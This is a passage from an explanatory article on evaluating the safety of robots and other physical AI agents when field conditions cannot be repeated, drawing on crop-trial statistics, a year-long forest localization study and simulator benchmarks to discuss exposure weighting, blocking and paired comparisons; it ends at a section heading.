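# Safety evaluation of robots and other physical agents when test conditions cannot be replayed

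## Why a physical test cannot be repeated exactly

Safety evaluation of robots means running trials to find out how often a robot fails or causes harm in the places where people intend to use it. It covers embodied agents in general, which are systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as mobile robots, robot arms, drones and driverless cars. The evaluation usually tests the agent's policy, the software that turns its observations (camera images, range readings, wheel speeds) into actions. A run is one attempt at a task or a route from start to finish. The conditions of a run are everything outside the policy that can affect it, including the weather, the light, the ground, nearby objects and people, and wear on the robot's hardware.

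People who test ordinary software can easily compare two versions of a program by storing an input, running both versions on it and comparing the outputs. If something goes wrong, they can run the same input again with one thing changed. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through screens or robot bodies, rates tests with fixed inputs as easier to reproduce. Tests on real robots add variation from hardware, calibration, the arrangement of the scene and human intervention.

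Replay means running a policy again under the same conditions as an earlier run. It is routine for software but strictly impossible for a robot outdoors, though simulation can imitate it. The rain, the low sun and the pedestrian who stepped off the kerb are gone when the run ends. A recording helps only so far, because a policy's actions partly determine what it senses next. If a car brakes half a second earlier than the car in the recording, it is in a different scene from then on, and the recording has no images of that scene. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots that handle objects. The same model can produce different outcomes on the same physical setup, so a fixed set of stored observations cannot capture how good it is.

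A laboratory bench comes closer to exact repetition, but the hardware still changes between runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the same command can produce a different interaction as gripper pads wear, a camera mount shifts or motors warm up. In an experiment reported in Cowling (2026), *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, a small robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket from ten fixed ball positions. An operator mistakenly ran one policy through all ten positions twice, ten minutes apart and in similar light. The policy scored 7 out of 10 both times, but the outcomes matched at only 6 of the 10 positions. Two unrelated sets of runs with that success rate would match at 5.8 positions on average. Ten pairs are too few to settle much, but they give no sign that returning the ball to the same position reproduced the same run.

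*CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, acknowledges that nobody can reset a real robot to an identical state. It describes the usual remedy, which is to reuse the same starting layouts for every policy so that differences in success come from the policy and not from the luck of its starting position. This is sensible because it removes one source of luck, but Cowling's two blocks give some idea of how much luck can remain.

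### Three things people call repeatability

Researchers use "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" for at least three activities, and they disagree about which word refers to which. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) includes an appendix titled "A Brief Overview of a Confused Taxonomy".

Rerunning the same data means running the same code on stored observations and checking that it produces the same numbers. The US National Academies call this reproducibility. It catches bugs and careless reporting, but it gives no information about how the robot would perform on another day.

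Measurement scientists use "repeatability" to mean repeating a trial under controlled conditions. Their international vocabulary, quoted in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and a short time between measurements. Cowling's accidental second block nearly meets these conditions. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) points out that roboticists have long used the word more narrowly, for an inherent property of robot arms, alongside accuracy.

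To confirm a result independently, someone collects new data, perhaps with another robot at another site, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The National Academies call this replicability. But *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), which collects the competing definitions, quotes the researcher Drummond, who uses the terms the opposite way: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

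Whatever they are called, these activities differ in how much money and time they take and in whether they are possible. A team with a field robot cannot repeat a trial exactly, but it can usually rerun its analysis of the recorded data, and it can seek independent confirmation if it has the money and time.

### Factors that nobody can set

Agricultural researchers faced this problem long before roboticists did. *Principles and Practice of Field Experimentation* (1935), a handbook for crop trials, defines the "true" yield of a piece of land as the average over an infinite repetition of the experiment under standard conditions, but acknowledges that the experiment can be repeated only in successive seasons, which changes essential conditions. The true yield is therefore an abstraction that experimenters can estimate but cannot determine exactly.

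In the same year, the statistician R. A. Fisher published *The Design of Experiments*, which distinguished definite factors from indefinite ones. A factor is definite if the experimenter can set it and set it again next year, as with the variety of wheat or the dose of fertilizer. In a passage about an experiment on ten farms over five seasons, quoted by Piepho (2026) in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments*, Fisher called farms and seasons "indefinite". A trial may show beyond doubt that the farms differ, but "we have no means of reproducing such different conditions at will". Randomization and blocking make comparisons fair within a trial, but they cannot reproduce a season's weather. To deal with this, Fisher treated the farms as a sample from a larger population and used the variation among them to measure the error.

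The distinction applies to robots with little change. The policy version, its speed limit and the route are definite factors, while the site, the season and the crowd are indefinite. Some conditions can be either, depending on the setting. Light, for example, is definite in a windowless laboratory with a dimmer switch and indefinite in a car park. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) tested robots in public places and recorded the weather, background noise, network quality and number of visitors, which it could not control.

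### A year in a Quebec forest

*One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how indefinite factors affect a robot over twelve months. The group, at Université Laval, drove a half-tonne ground vehicle along six routes through a boreal forest north of Quebec City, using wheels or, in deep winter, tracks. The routes ranged from a 300 m paved loop to 2.2 km of forest road and quarry. The team covered each route 9 to 12 times and collected 64 km of data. Temperatures over the year ranged from −34 °C to 25 °C. The recording days were milder, with daily averages between −19 °C and 18 °C, according to the dataset paper, *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026).

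The group was testing nine programs for localization, the part of a driving policy that estimates where the robot is. The programs used data from wheel and motion sensors, lidar (a laser range scanner), radar or cameras. People steered the vehicle by hand on most runs. Each drive happened only once, but the team later fed the recordings to all nine programs, so every program was tested on the same data, with the same snow. This comparison works because a program that is not steering cannot change what the sensors record.

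Boxan and colleagues sort the troubles of a long deployment into disturbances, which are short events such as a collision or a software crash, and stressors, which act over a long time, such as accumulated snow or the short days of winter. The two lie on a continuum, and rain or wheel slip can be either. From this the authors build three definitions:

- A fragile system fails shortly after a disturbance or under stress. Its error grows faster than in proportion, or it stops without warning.
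- A robust system keeps up a degree of performance under disturbance or stress, with an error that grows more slowly than in proportion over time.
- A resilient system recovers afterwards. Recovery can be complete, with the error back at its normal level, or only partial.

They offer these terms as a qualitative vocabulary and decline to label each program. In the forest, disturbances and stressors occur together, and nobody can remove one to see the effects of the others.

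A program counted as failed only if its last position estimate came before 95% of the run had elapsed. If it kept going to the end with a badly wrong position, the mistake appears in the error figures instead. Over the whole year, Radar Teach and Repeat, a radar program, failed on 17% of runs, mostly at one creek crossing, where the vehicle tipped downhill and the radar scanned the ground on one side and the sky on the other. DROID-SLAM, a camera program, failed on 5.1% of runs without its map-correcting stage, and those failures came from a night deployment. The lidar programs, also run without map correction, failed once between them, because a number in the motion-sensor data was too large for its storage slot, a fault unrelated to the forest.

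The study reports errors for each season, not failure rates. For the simplest method, which uses only wheel and motion sensors, the median error in distance travelled was less than 0.9% in summer and 1.8% in autumn and winter. A lidar program called WILN stayed under 0.6% in all three seasons. Cameras were affected most because untouched snow in front of the vehicle looks blank. The share of trackable features that the program ORB-SLAM3 found in the lower half of the picture fell from 56% in summer to 1.8% in winter. There is no result for spring because the team had too few recordings.

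The team also gave five of the programs a map from one date and had them navigate it using data from another.

| Program | Sensor | Result with a map from another season |
|---|---|---|
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar | Errors close to those it had without a prior map; some failures on one November date, probably from a software fault |
| WILN | Lidar | Finished most routes, but its error reached 44.5% with a summer map and winter data |
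| Radar Teach and Repeat | Radar | Lost its place at the start whenever winter data came in, except in the summer-to-winter pairing, where it lasted for 10% of the route |
| ORB-SLAM3 | Stereo camera | Lost its place within the first 100 m |
| cuVSLAM | Stereo camera | Never found its starting position |

Matching the season did not guarantee similar conditions either. WILN lost 32% of the route when it used a January map in March, although both dates count as winter. Snow depth is an equally unreliable guide. In late November the vehicle drove through 40 cm of fresh snow without trouble, but in mid-April its wheels spun freely in about the same depth of wet, dense snow. A tester who waited for another 40 cm of snow could therefore still fail to reproduce the conditions of the November run.

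### Task failure and harmful event

None of these failure rates is a rate of harm. A task failure is a run that does not achieve its goal, whether or not anyone or anything was in danger. A harmful event is a collision, an injury, damage or an unsafe contact. In the forest the two came apart completely. The radar program's 17% refers to software that stopped while processing recordings on a computer, where it could hurt nobody. Meanwhile the vehicle hit things 20 times. Eighteen of those were small knocks, mostly against boulders and young trees, and the other two were against a gate and a sign post. The team saw no direct effect of any of them on localization. (With people at the controls for most of the driving, the collisions are no evidence about a policy.)

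Confusing task failures with safety failures can make a robot look safer or more dangerous than it is. A delivery robot that halts whenever it is unsure will fail many tasks but injure few people. Another robot may always arrive on time because it passes too close to people.

### What goes wrong when conditions cannot be held still

A measured difference between two systems may come from a difference in their test conditions. In the dataset paper by Boxan and colleagues, the same lidar program, using a map from January, had a mean error on one 1.9 km route of 4.3% on 10 March and 46.5% on 14 October, when it failed at a turn where the map contained high snowbanks. A company that had tested version 1 in March and version 2 in October would have found version 2 ten times worse, even if the two versions were identical. Cowling's experiment had a milder form of this problem. It compared success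 in normal and low light, but all the normal-light runs took place on one day and all the low-light runs on the next, so the effect of the light cannot be separated from the effect of anything else that changed overnight.

The other problem is that a result may not hold in conditions the robot has not met yet. On the same forest route, the camera program ORB-SLAM3 had the lowest error of four methods on four of the nine dates. But on 3 November, a rainy night, it could not match enough features to produce a track long enough to score. A team that had finished testing in October would have no record of this failure, and even a full year of driving, which is expensive, covers only one winter.

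Results also vary by chance, and the standard way to account for this is a confidence interval, which gives a range for an average. If many teams ran the same kind of study and each computed a 95% interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Cowling counted 20 successes in 40 runs in normal light and 19 in 40 in low light. The change was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19, so the result is consistent with either a serious loss of performance or a serious gain.

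More runs narrow the interval, though slowly. For a robot scored on $K$ randomly chosen scenes, Gläßer and colleagues give the half-width as

$$h = z\sqrt{V/K},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval and $V$ is the variance of the score on a single scene. That variance includes both the luck of individual attempts and the differences in difficulty between scenes. Halving the width takes four times as many scenes.

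The formula assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the population the claim is about, which is often untrue of field data. In the forest study, the radar program failed on about ten of 60 drives, or 17%. If the drives were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 9% to 28%. But most of the failures happened at the same creek crossing, which lies on two of the six routes. The true rate could be well below 9% in a forest with no such crossing, and well above 28% in one with a creek on every route.

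## Defining which conditions a safety claim covers

A failure rate measures how often a policy fails under a particular distribution of conditions. The radar program's 17% failure rate, for example, applies to six routes in one Quebec forest over one year. Anyone who quotes a failure rate therefore has to specify the distribution it applies to.

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, put this as an equation. For a model $m$ under test conditions $c$, the success rate is

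$$S(m,c) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m,c],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for a run that fails, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over starting positions and chance events. The failure rate is $1 - S$. The team then held $m$ fixed and changed $c$ one part at a time, which they could do exactly because they worked in simulation.

### How far a score can move

The study covered ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. Researchers usually compare such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, each with 50 fixed starting layouts. The layouts barely vary. In six of the ten tasks that involve picking up a named object, the object sits in the same place in all 50 layouts, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm.

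Ide and colleagues moved the object by 4 to 12 cm. To exclude positions that might have made a task impossible, they kept only the 27 (out of 50) combinations of task and position at which a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. π0.5 and X-VLA had similar success rates on the standard layouts (98.2% and 97.8%), but with the object moved, π0.5 fell to 89.5% and X-VLA to 22.1%. In one task, X-VLA succeeded on every layout before the object was moved 8 cm and failed on every layout afterward.

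The benchmark gives moved objects no weight. If half the objects in a real kitchen stood in the standard places and half in the moved ones, and success rates stayed the same, π0.5 would succeed about 94% of the time and X-VLA about 60%. The team chose positions with the help of another model, which could have favoured models that resemble it, so they repeated the selection with other models and thresholds. In 90 of 92 comparisons between pairs of models, the same model still did better.

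The wording of the instructions also affected some models' scores. LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark, adds leftover software settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to the end of 85% of its instructions. Removing them raised the score of a model called SmolVLA-LP from 7.3% to 59.0% on the object tasks. Eight of the ten models changed by no more than 8.2 percentage points on any group of tasks. The model π0 went from leading SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points to trailing it by 12.4 when the stray text was removed. Such reversals were rare, and most changes in conditions altered the size of a lead but not which model was ahead.

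Ide and colleagues also varied the number of actions a model carries out before it observes the scene again. This number is part of the policy, not an outside condition, but people can easily leave it out when they quote a score. When π0.5 carried out 10 actions at a time instead of its default 50, its score rose from 85.7% to 98.2% on the standard layouts and from 40.2% to 89.5% on the moved ones.

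All of these are task failures in a simulator, and the study did not measure harm. The study is good evidence that a score depends on the test conditions. But the scores on moved objects agreed with rankings from real robots no better than the standard scores did, so the study gives no reason to think that moving the objects makes scores better predictors of real performance.

### Writing the conditions down

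A field tester has to specify the full set of places and times to which a conclusion is meant to apply, and how often each occurs. Plant breeders call this the target population of environments. Piepho credits the term to Comstock and Moll (1963) and finds it very close to Fisher's view of farms and seasons as a sample from something larger. Cooper, Voss-Fels and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling G × E × M interactions to close on-farm yield-gaps*, credit the concept to Comstock alone and describe the population as a list of environment types, such as "drought at flowering", with the frequency of each.

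Fischer, Fukai and colleagues (2012), in *Field Phenotyping Strategies and Breeding for Adaptation of Rice to Drought*, explain how rice breeders draw up such a list of conditions. Breeders start from maps of water availability, ask farmers which fields dry out, and record water levels through the season to sort droughts into early, mid-season and late. Drought losses can differ greatly over short distances. Thai farmers estimated that late drought reduced yields by 45–50% in fields at the top of a slope but by 15–20% halfway down.

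Two warnings to crop breeders also apply to robots. Breeders should check that their trials represent farmers' fields and not only the experiment station, which often has irrigation. They should also keep the results of trials that drought ruined. A robot team would make the same mistakes if it tested only on a private track, or if it canceled tests during storms and then reported its failure rate as the rate for the whole year.

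Fischer and colleagues want the environments in a population to be similar enough for one variety to do well in all of them, and a breeder can serve the remaining fields with another variety. A safety tester, by contrast, must include every environment where people will use the robot, such as a steep, badly lit street, even if the robot does badly there.

Vehicle engineers use a related idea, the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a manufacturer designs a driving system to work. It typically covers road types, areas, speeds, weather and time of day. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and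 real-world trials. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that this requirement applies within the system's operational design domain. The rules are not yet fully in force. Governments have six months to object to a draft regulation that the UN Secretary-General received on 28 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

An operational design domain is a boundary, so a condition is either inside it or outside. A target population also includes how often each condition occurs. For an imaginary pavement delivery robot, the two might look like this:

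| | Operational design domain | Target population of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Pavements in four named districts | 40% of runs in the old town, 60% in the three newer districts |
| Seasons | All year, except when snow is lying | All seasons, with the most runs in December |
| Hours | 6 a.m. to midnight | 77% of runs in daylight, 23% after dark |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 10 mm an hour | 90% of runs dry, 10% in rain |
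| People | Any number of pedestrians | Crowds outside schools on 5% of runs |

A manufacturer could test in every condition in the middle column and still get the average failure rate badly wrong, because the average depends on the frequencies in the right-hand column.

### Weighting by exposure

Suppose a tester knows the failure rate $p_k$ in each condition $k$. The rate for the whole population is

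$$p = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of exposure that falls in condition $k$, and the shares add up to 1. Exposure is the amount of operation in which something could go wrong, counted in runs, hours or miles.

Take a robot that fails on 1% of runs on dry days, 2% on dry nights and 8% in rain. Its overall rate depends on where and when it runs:

| Mix of runs | Dry day | Dry night | Rain | Overall failure rate |
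|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Test campaign | 95% | 5% | 0% | 1.05% |
| A rainy site | 40% | 20% | 40% | 4.0% |

The policy is identical in all three rows. The campaign's 1.05% is a correct description of the campaign, but it is little more than half the rate in the target population and about a quarter of the rate at the rainy site. Reweighting cannot repair it, because the team never ran the robot in rain and so has no rain figure to put into the sum. (For a condition with no runs, the most a tester can give is an upper bound.)

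Exposure must be measured in the same unit as the failure rate. If a robot covers 10% of its miles in rain but drives at half its usual speed in those conditions, rain accounts for 18% of its hours. Weighting failures per hour by share of miles would therefore give the wrong overall rate.

Operators can also change the weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that farmers make water stress less frequent by planting fewer seeds or changing their irrigation. An operator who keeps the delivery robot indoors when it rains removes rain from the population and lowers the failure rate from 1.9% to about 1.2% without changing the policy. This improves safety as long as someone does keep the robot in. Weights can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. Cooper and colleagues say that people running Australian sorghum trials could mistake a gradual change in how often each kind of drought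 occurs for random background variation. A delivery company might likewise miss a slow increase in night orders.

### Average, per-condition and worst-condition claims

"The robot fails on 1.9% of runs" gives an average. It is useful to an operator who wants to know how many failures to expect in a year, but it doesn't show the conditions in which they happen. In the target population, runs in rain make up 10% of the total but account for 42% of the failures.

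A per-condition claim gives the three rates separately, so anyone with a different mix of weather can calculate their own average, as the rainy site did. This works only if rain at the new site is like rain at the old one, which may not be true. In the Quebec forest, two snowfalls of about 40 cm had opposite effects on the same vehicle.

A worst-condition claim gives only the highest rate, such as "no more than 8% in any listed condition". It doesn't weight conditions by how often they occur, so it still holds if those frequencies change. For harmful events, it is often fairer than a weighted average, because a good record on dry days doesn't protect people who meet the robot in the rain.

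However, the worst rate depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Suppose the robot fails on 4% of runs in drizzle and 20% in downpours, and a quarter of its rainy runs are in downpours. The overall rate for rain is still 8%, but the worst rate is now 20%. Cooper and colleagues let the breeder choose between coarse and fine categories based on existing knowledge and budget. A tester making a safety claim needs to state that choice, since merging categories can make the worst rate look better. Very fine categories may each contain too few runs to give a reliable rate.

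### New years and new places

The population of conditions also includes future ones. *Modelling of Genotype by Environment Interaction and Prediction of Complex Traits* (Bustos-Korts, 2017) defines it as the future growing conditions of the varieties that a breeding programme produces. No trial can sample next year's conditions, so a tester has to decide what the past results should predict.

Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues (2025), in *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments*, distinguish four targets. They worked with rice trials in Bangladesh, which compared varieties at eight or nine locations a year between 2001 and 2022. With "policy" in place of "variety", their targets and the uncertainty attached to each are:

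| Target of prediction | Example for a robot | Added variance, one policy | Added variance, difference between two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term mean over the population | Average over all sites and many years | None | None |
| A new year, averaged over the population | The whole fleet's rate next year | $\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_{PY}^2$ | $2\sigma_{PY}^2$ |
| Long-term mean at a new location | One new site's average over many years | $\sigma_L^2+\sigma_{PL}^2$ | $2\sigma_{PL}^2$ |
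| A new year at a new location | One new site's rate next year | $\sigma_L^2+\sigma_{PL}^2+\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_{PY}^2+\sigma_{LY}^2+\sigma_{PLY}^2$ | $2(\sigma_{PL}^2+\sigma_{PY}^2+\sigma_{PLY}^2)$ |

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The subscripts $L$, $Y$ and $LY$ mark effects of location, year and their combination that are the same for all policies. A $P$ in the subscript marks effects that differ between policies, such as when darkness at a site reduces one camera program's performance more than others'. These variances add to the ordinary uncertainty from a limited number of trials. Regression on recorded weather and soil can explain some of the variation, but then next year's weather becomes another unknown.

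For advice to farmers, Hrachov and colleagues consider a new location and a future year the most relevant case, since the farm is almost never one of the trial sites and the harvest is still to come. A safety decision is usually in the same position. A hospital that buys a delivery robot wants to know what will happen in its own corridors next year, and the developer has tested the robot in other hospitals in earlier years. A regulator responsible for a whole fleet may care more about next year's average over the population. The long-term mean has the least uncertainty, which makes it attractive to quote, but no particular site experiences it in any particular year. (A warehouse that has already tested the robot in its own building falls outside the four targets, because only the year is new.)

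The added variance can differ greatly between the targets. In a hypothetical example, two policies each fail on about 15% of runs, and the variance components, in squared percentage points, are $\sigma_L^2=4$, $\sigma_Y^2=2$, $\sigma_{LY}^2=2$, $\sigma_{PL}^2=1$ and $\sigma_{PY}^2=\sigma_{PLY}^2=0.5$. At a new site in a new year, the added variance is 10 for one policy (a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points) and 4 for the difference between the two policies (a standard deviation of 2.0).

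### Relative and absolute claims

The right-hand column of the table above shows why relative claims are easier to support than absolute ones. Suppose the claim is relative, such as "Version 2 fails less often than version 1." If a new site raises both failure rates by the same amount, the increase cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. An absolute claim, such as "Version 2 fails on fewer than 2% of runs," involves no subtraction, so the full increase counts against it.

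A condition's effect cancels out of the difference between two versions only if it adds the same amount to both, as Piepho notes for crop trials. Conditions do not always affect failure rates this way. If rain triples the failure rate of both versions, rates of 1% and 2% become 3% and 6%, and the difference grows from one percentage point to three. The ratio stays the same, so in such a case it is safer to apply the ratio than the difference to a new site.

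A relative claim is enough for choosing between two versions of a robot when one of them will run anyway, but not for deciding whether to run a robot at all, since the better version can still be too dangerous. The UN standard of a competent human driver is relative in form, but it has the advantage of a relative claim only if the human and the machine face the same conditions. A car that drives only in dry weather on wide roads will compare well with human crash rates from all roads in all weather, but this is little evidence of which drives better.

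### Conditions that nobody listed

An obvious objection is that nobody can list every condition that matters. In experiments by Ide and colleagues, adding two neutral words to the end of the instruction lowered SmolVLA-LP's success by 76 points, and few people would have thought to list that condition for a robot arm. A robot outdoors encounters far more conditions than an arm in a simulator, and a long list of weather limits and road types may give false confidence.

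The objection is right about completeness, but an incomplete list is still useful if the tester publishes it, because other people can then check and extend it. In discussions of the draft UN driving rules, for example, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts who reviewed the proposal noted that a table in an annex already listed animals. They could settle that point by looking it up, which would have been impossible if the manufacturer had promised only that its cars were safe on the road. Fischer and colleagues also treat defining a target population as continuing work, and advise breeders to keep measuring water in their trials and to include reference varieties with known responses.

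A tester can also estimate how much the list leaves out. Suppose a share $u$ of real runs fits no listed condition, and the failure rate within the listed conditions is $p$. The overall failure rate then lies between $(1-u)p$, if none of the unlisted runs fail, and $(1-u)p+u$, if all of them do. With $p=1.9\%$ and $u=2\%$, the range is 1.9% to 3.9%. The upper end is pessimistic, but it shows how much the unlisted conditions could raise the failure rate, and operators can reduce it by adding the most common unlisted conditions to the list and testing them.

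This works only for conditions that somebody recognises as missing. A low sun that blinds the camera for ten minutes each evening may go unnoticed within "dry day". Its effect on the 1% then depends on how many test runs happened to fall in those ten minutes, and a team that always tests in the morning will miss it. If the team picks test times at random from the robot's working hours, evening runs will be about as common as in service, and the average will include the sun's effect even though nobody has thought of it.

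## Comparing systems within the same passing conditions

To compare two versions of a policy fairly, a tester has to run both before conditions change, which outdoors may happen within an hour or an afternoon. Crop researchers developed methods for this in the 1920s, but roboticists were slow to adopt them, partly because laboratory conditions seem to stay constant on their own.

### An unchanged policy that seemed to change

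*The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes an experiment at Google in which two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months. The software and the learned model stayed the same, and nobody deliberately changed anything else. The team compared the success rate in earlier periods with that of the last two weeks. If conditions had been constant, nearly all the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should have contained zero, but only one did. Anyone who treated each period as a test of a different model would have concluded that the model from weeks 13 and 14 was the best and the model from weeks 9 and 10 the worst.

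The team then shuffled the same runs at random into the same number of groups, and the intervals now contained zero, as they should for a single unchanged policy. A few other tasks gave similar results. Shuffling was almost bound to produce this result, since it spreads every good and bad week over all the groups. The result before shuffling is surprising, because a bin of foam dice in a laboratory is about as controlled as a robot's surroundings can be.

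Bose and Kuang list knocks, wear, lighting and battery charge among the things that can shift results, but they do not trace the differences to any of them. They also point out that more runs would not have helped. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for a change that affects every run in a fortnight. More runs would have narrowed the intervals and made the false differences look even more convincing.

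Crop researchers call this kind of experiment a uniformity trial. They sow a whole field with one variety, treat it all alike and harvest it in small plots, so any differences between plots come from the soil and measurement. In 1911, Mercer and Hall published yields from such trials of wheat and of mangolds, a root crop. Fisher used the mangold yields in his 1925 book to try out experimental designs. He assigned imaginary treatments to the plots, so any difference the analysis found between treatments was an error. A robot team can run the same check by testing one version under two names.

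### Replication, randomization and blocking

Fisher explained the three parts of his method most clearly in a 1926 essay. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher could not then have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analysed in this way.

Replication means running each system more than once. With a single run each, the tester cannot tell whether one system is better or only did better by chance. Repeated runs show how much a system's results vary when its policy stays the same, and the tester can judge the difference between systems against that variation.

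Blocking means grouping runs made under conditions as alike as possible and comparing systems only within each group. The tester chooses the block based on what changes most. A block might be one hour if light and foot traffic change quickly, one battery charge if the motors weaken as the battery drains, or one stretch of path if the ground is uneven. Every system runs in every block, so anything that affects them all equally, such as an hour's drizzle, cancels out of the comparison.

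Randomization means drawing the order of the systems by lot, afresh in each block. It is needed because conditions change even within a block. The second run starts with a lower battery and perhaps on wetter ground, so if version 1 always goes first, version 2 always gets the worse conditions. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the standard warning against running every baseline trial in the morning and every trial of the new method in the afternoon. Drawing lots also protects against changes that nobody has noticed, which a tester could not balance by hand.

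The gain from blocking depends on how closely results within a block resemble each other. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one run's result and $\rho$ the correlation between two systems' results in the same block. The difference between the two results has variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2$. Averaged over $n$ blocks, this becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

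If the two runs in a block have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance is the same as for two separate sets of $n$ runs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance halves, so 40 blocks give the same precision as 80 separate runs of each system. If a block lasts too long, conditions vary more within it and $\rho$ falls. $\rho$ can become negative if the systems compete for a resource. For example, two robots might share one battery charge, and a long successful run by the first might leave too little for the second. Pairing then makes the comparison less precise.

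*Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, a 2020 paper on the statistics of blocking, advises against analysing a blocked experiment as if the tester had assigned all the runs at random. That analysis usually overstates the uncertainty, and by more when the blocks differ more, so a tester who uses it may miss a real difference between systems.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence many times. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single network run and claims a sample of a million. The packets share one network layout and one set of random events, so the student has one observation. Similarly, three runs of the same robot within one rainy hour take place in the same rain. The simplest remedy is to average the three runs and count the hour as one observation.

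### A worked example with forty blocks

Suppose a team runs two versions of a delivery robot, A and B, once each in 40 one-hour blocks, in random order. The results are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 18 blocks | 10 blocks |
| **A fails** | 2 blocks | 10 blocks |

Version A failed in 12 of the 40 blocks (30%) and version B in 20 (50%). Both versions had the same outcome in 28 blocks, so only the other 12 indicate which is better. B alone failed in 10 of those, and A alone failed in 2.

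If the versions were equally good, each of those 12 blocks would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of two or fewer heads in 12 tosses is

$$\frac{1+12+66}{2^{12}} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 0.019.$$

Doubling this, because B could equally have come out ahead, gives $p = 0.039$. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the team ignored the pairing and used the usual large-sample test for two separate groups of 40 runs, it would get a $p$ of about 0.07. At the customary threshold of 0.05, the team would therefore find a difference with the paired test but not with the unpaired one, using the same 80 runs.

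The interval for the difference is more informative than either $p$ value. The failure rates differ by 20 percentage points, and the approximate 95% interval is 4 to 36 points with pairing and −1 to 41 points without it. The correlation between the two versions' outcomes is 0.44, so 40 paired runs of each version are about as informative as 71 unpaired runs of each.

The $p$-value of 0.039 is sensitive to the outcome of a single block. If A alone had failed in just one of the ten blocks where B alone failed, $p$ would have been 0.15. The team has reasonable evidence that A fails less often than B in these conditions, but a poor estimate of how much less often.

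### Days, times of day and too many candidates

A tester may want to balance two kinds of change at once, such as the differences between days and the daily pattern of light and crowds. A Latin square does this by giving every system one run on each day and one run at each time of day. For four systems, a square might look like this:

| | 8 a.m. | 11 a.m. | 2 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
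| **Monday** | C | D | B | A |
| **Tuesday** | A | B | D | C |
| **Wednesday** | D | A | C | B |
| **Thursday** | B | C | A | D |

If Tuesday is wet, each of the four systems has one run in the wet. If the low sun at 5 p.m. makes driving harder, each system has one run at that hour. The team can draw a square at random by starting from any valid one and shuffling its rows, columns and letters.

Estimating the differences between days, times and systems leaves only six independent pieces of information (degrees of freedom) from the 16 runs for measuring error, so a team would normally repeat the exercise with new squares over several weeks. The analysis also assumes that the time of day has the same effect every day. For example, if the sun causes problems only on clear evenings and Thursday is the only clear day, system D alone will face those problems.

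A block may also be too small to hold every candidate. Suppose a battery charge lasts for four runs and the team has twelve new versions to screen. Plant breeders had a similar problem when they had too little seed to sow a new line more than once. Piepho describes the augmented design, which Federer proposed in 1956 as a solution. The breeder sows a few well-known varieties, called checks, in every block and adds each new line to only one block. The breeder can then judge from the checks how good or bad each block was.

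For the robot team, the check could be the version already in service. Each charge would include one run of the check and one run each of three new versions, so four charges would cover all twelve. Suppose the team measures how much room, in centimetres, each version leaves around a parked bicycle:

| | Check | New version | New version minus check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 1 | 40 cm | P: 46 cm | 6 cm |
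| Charge 2 | 28 cm | Q: 36 cm | 8 cm |

P left 10 cm more room than Q, but the check also did much better on the first charge. Relative to the check, Q left 2 cm more room than P.

This correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the check's result is also partly luck. If $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance left within a block and the check runs $r$ times in each block, a comparison between new versions in different blocks has variance

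$$2\sigma_e^2\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right),$$

compared with $2\sigma_e^2$ for two new versions in the same block. With one check run per block, the variance doubles. A lead of 2 cm from single runs would therefore be very weak evidence, and the design is better for deciding which versions deserve more testing than for choosing a winner. Breeders have also worried about spending so many plots on checks. A later variant, the partially replicated design, drops them and repeats some of the new lines.

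A check corrects only for conditions that affect it and the candidates in the same way. If the check steers by lidar and the candidates use cameras, its results are almost no help in estimating how much a dark evening affected the candidates.

### Gosset's case for a fixed order

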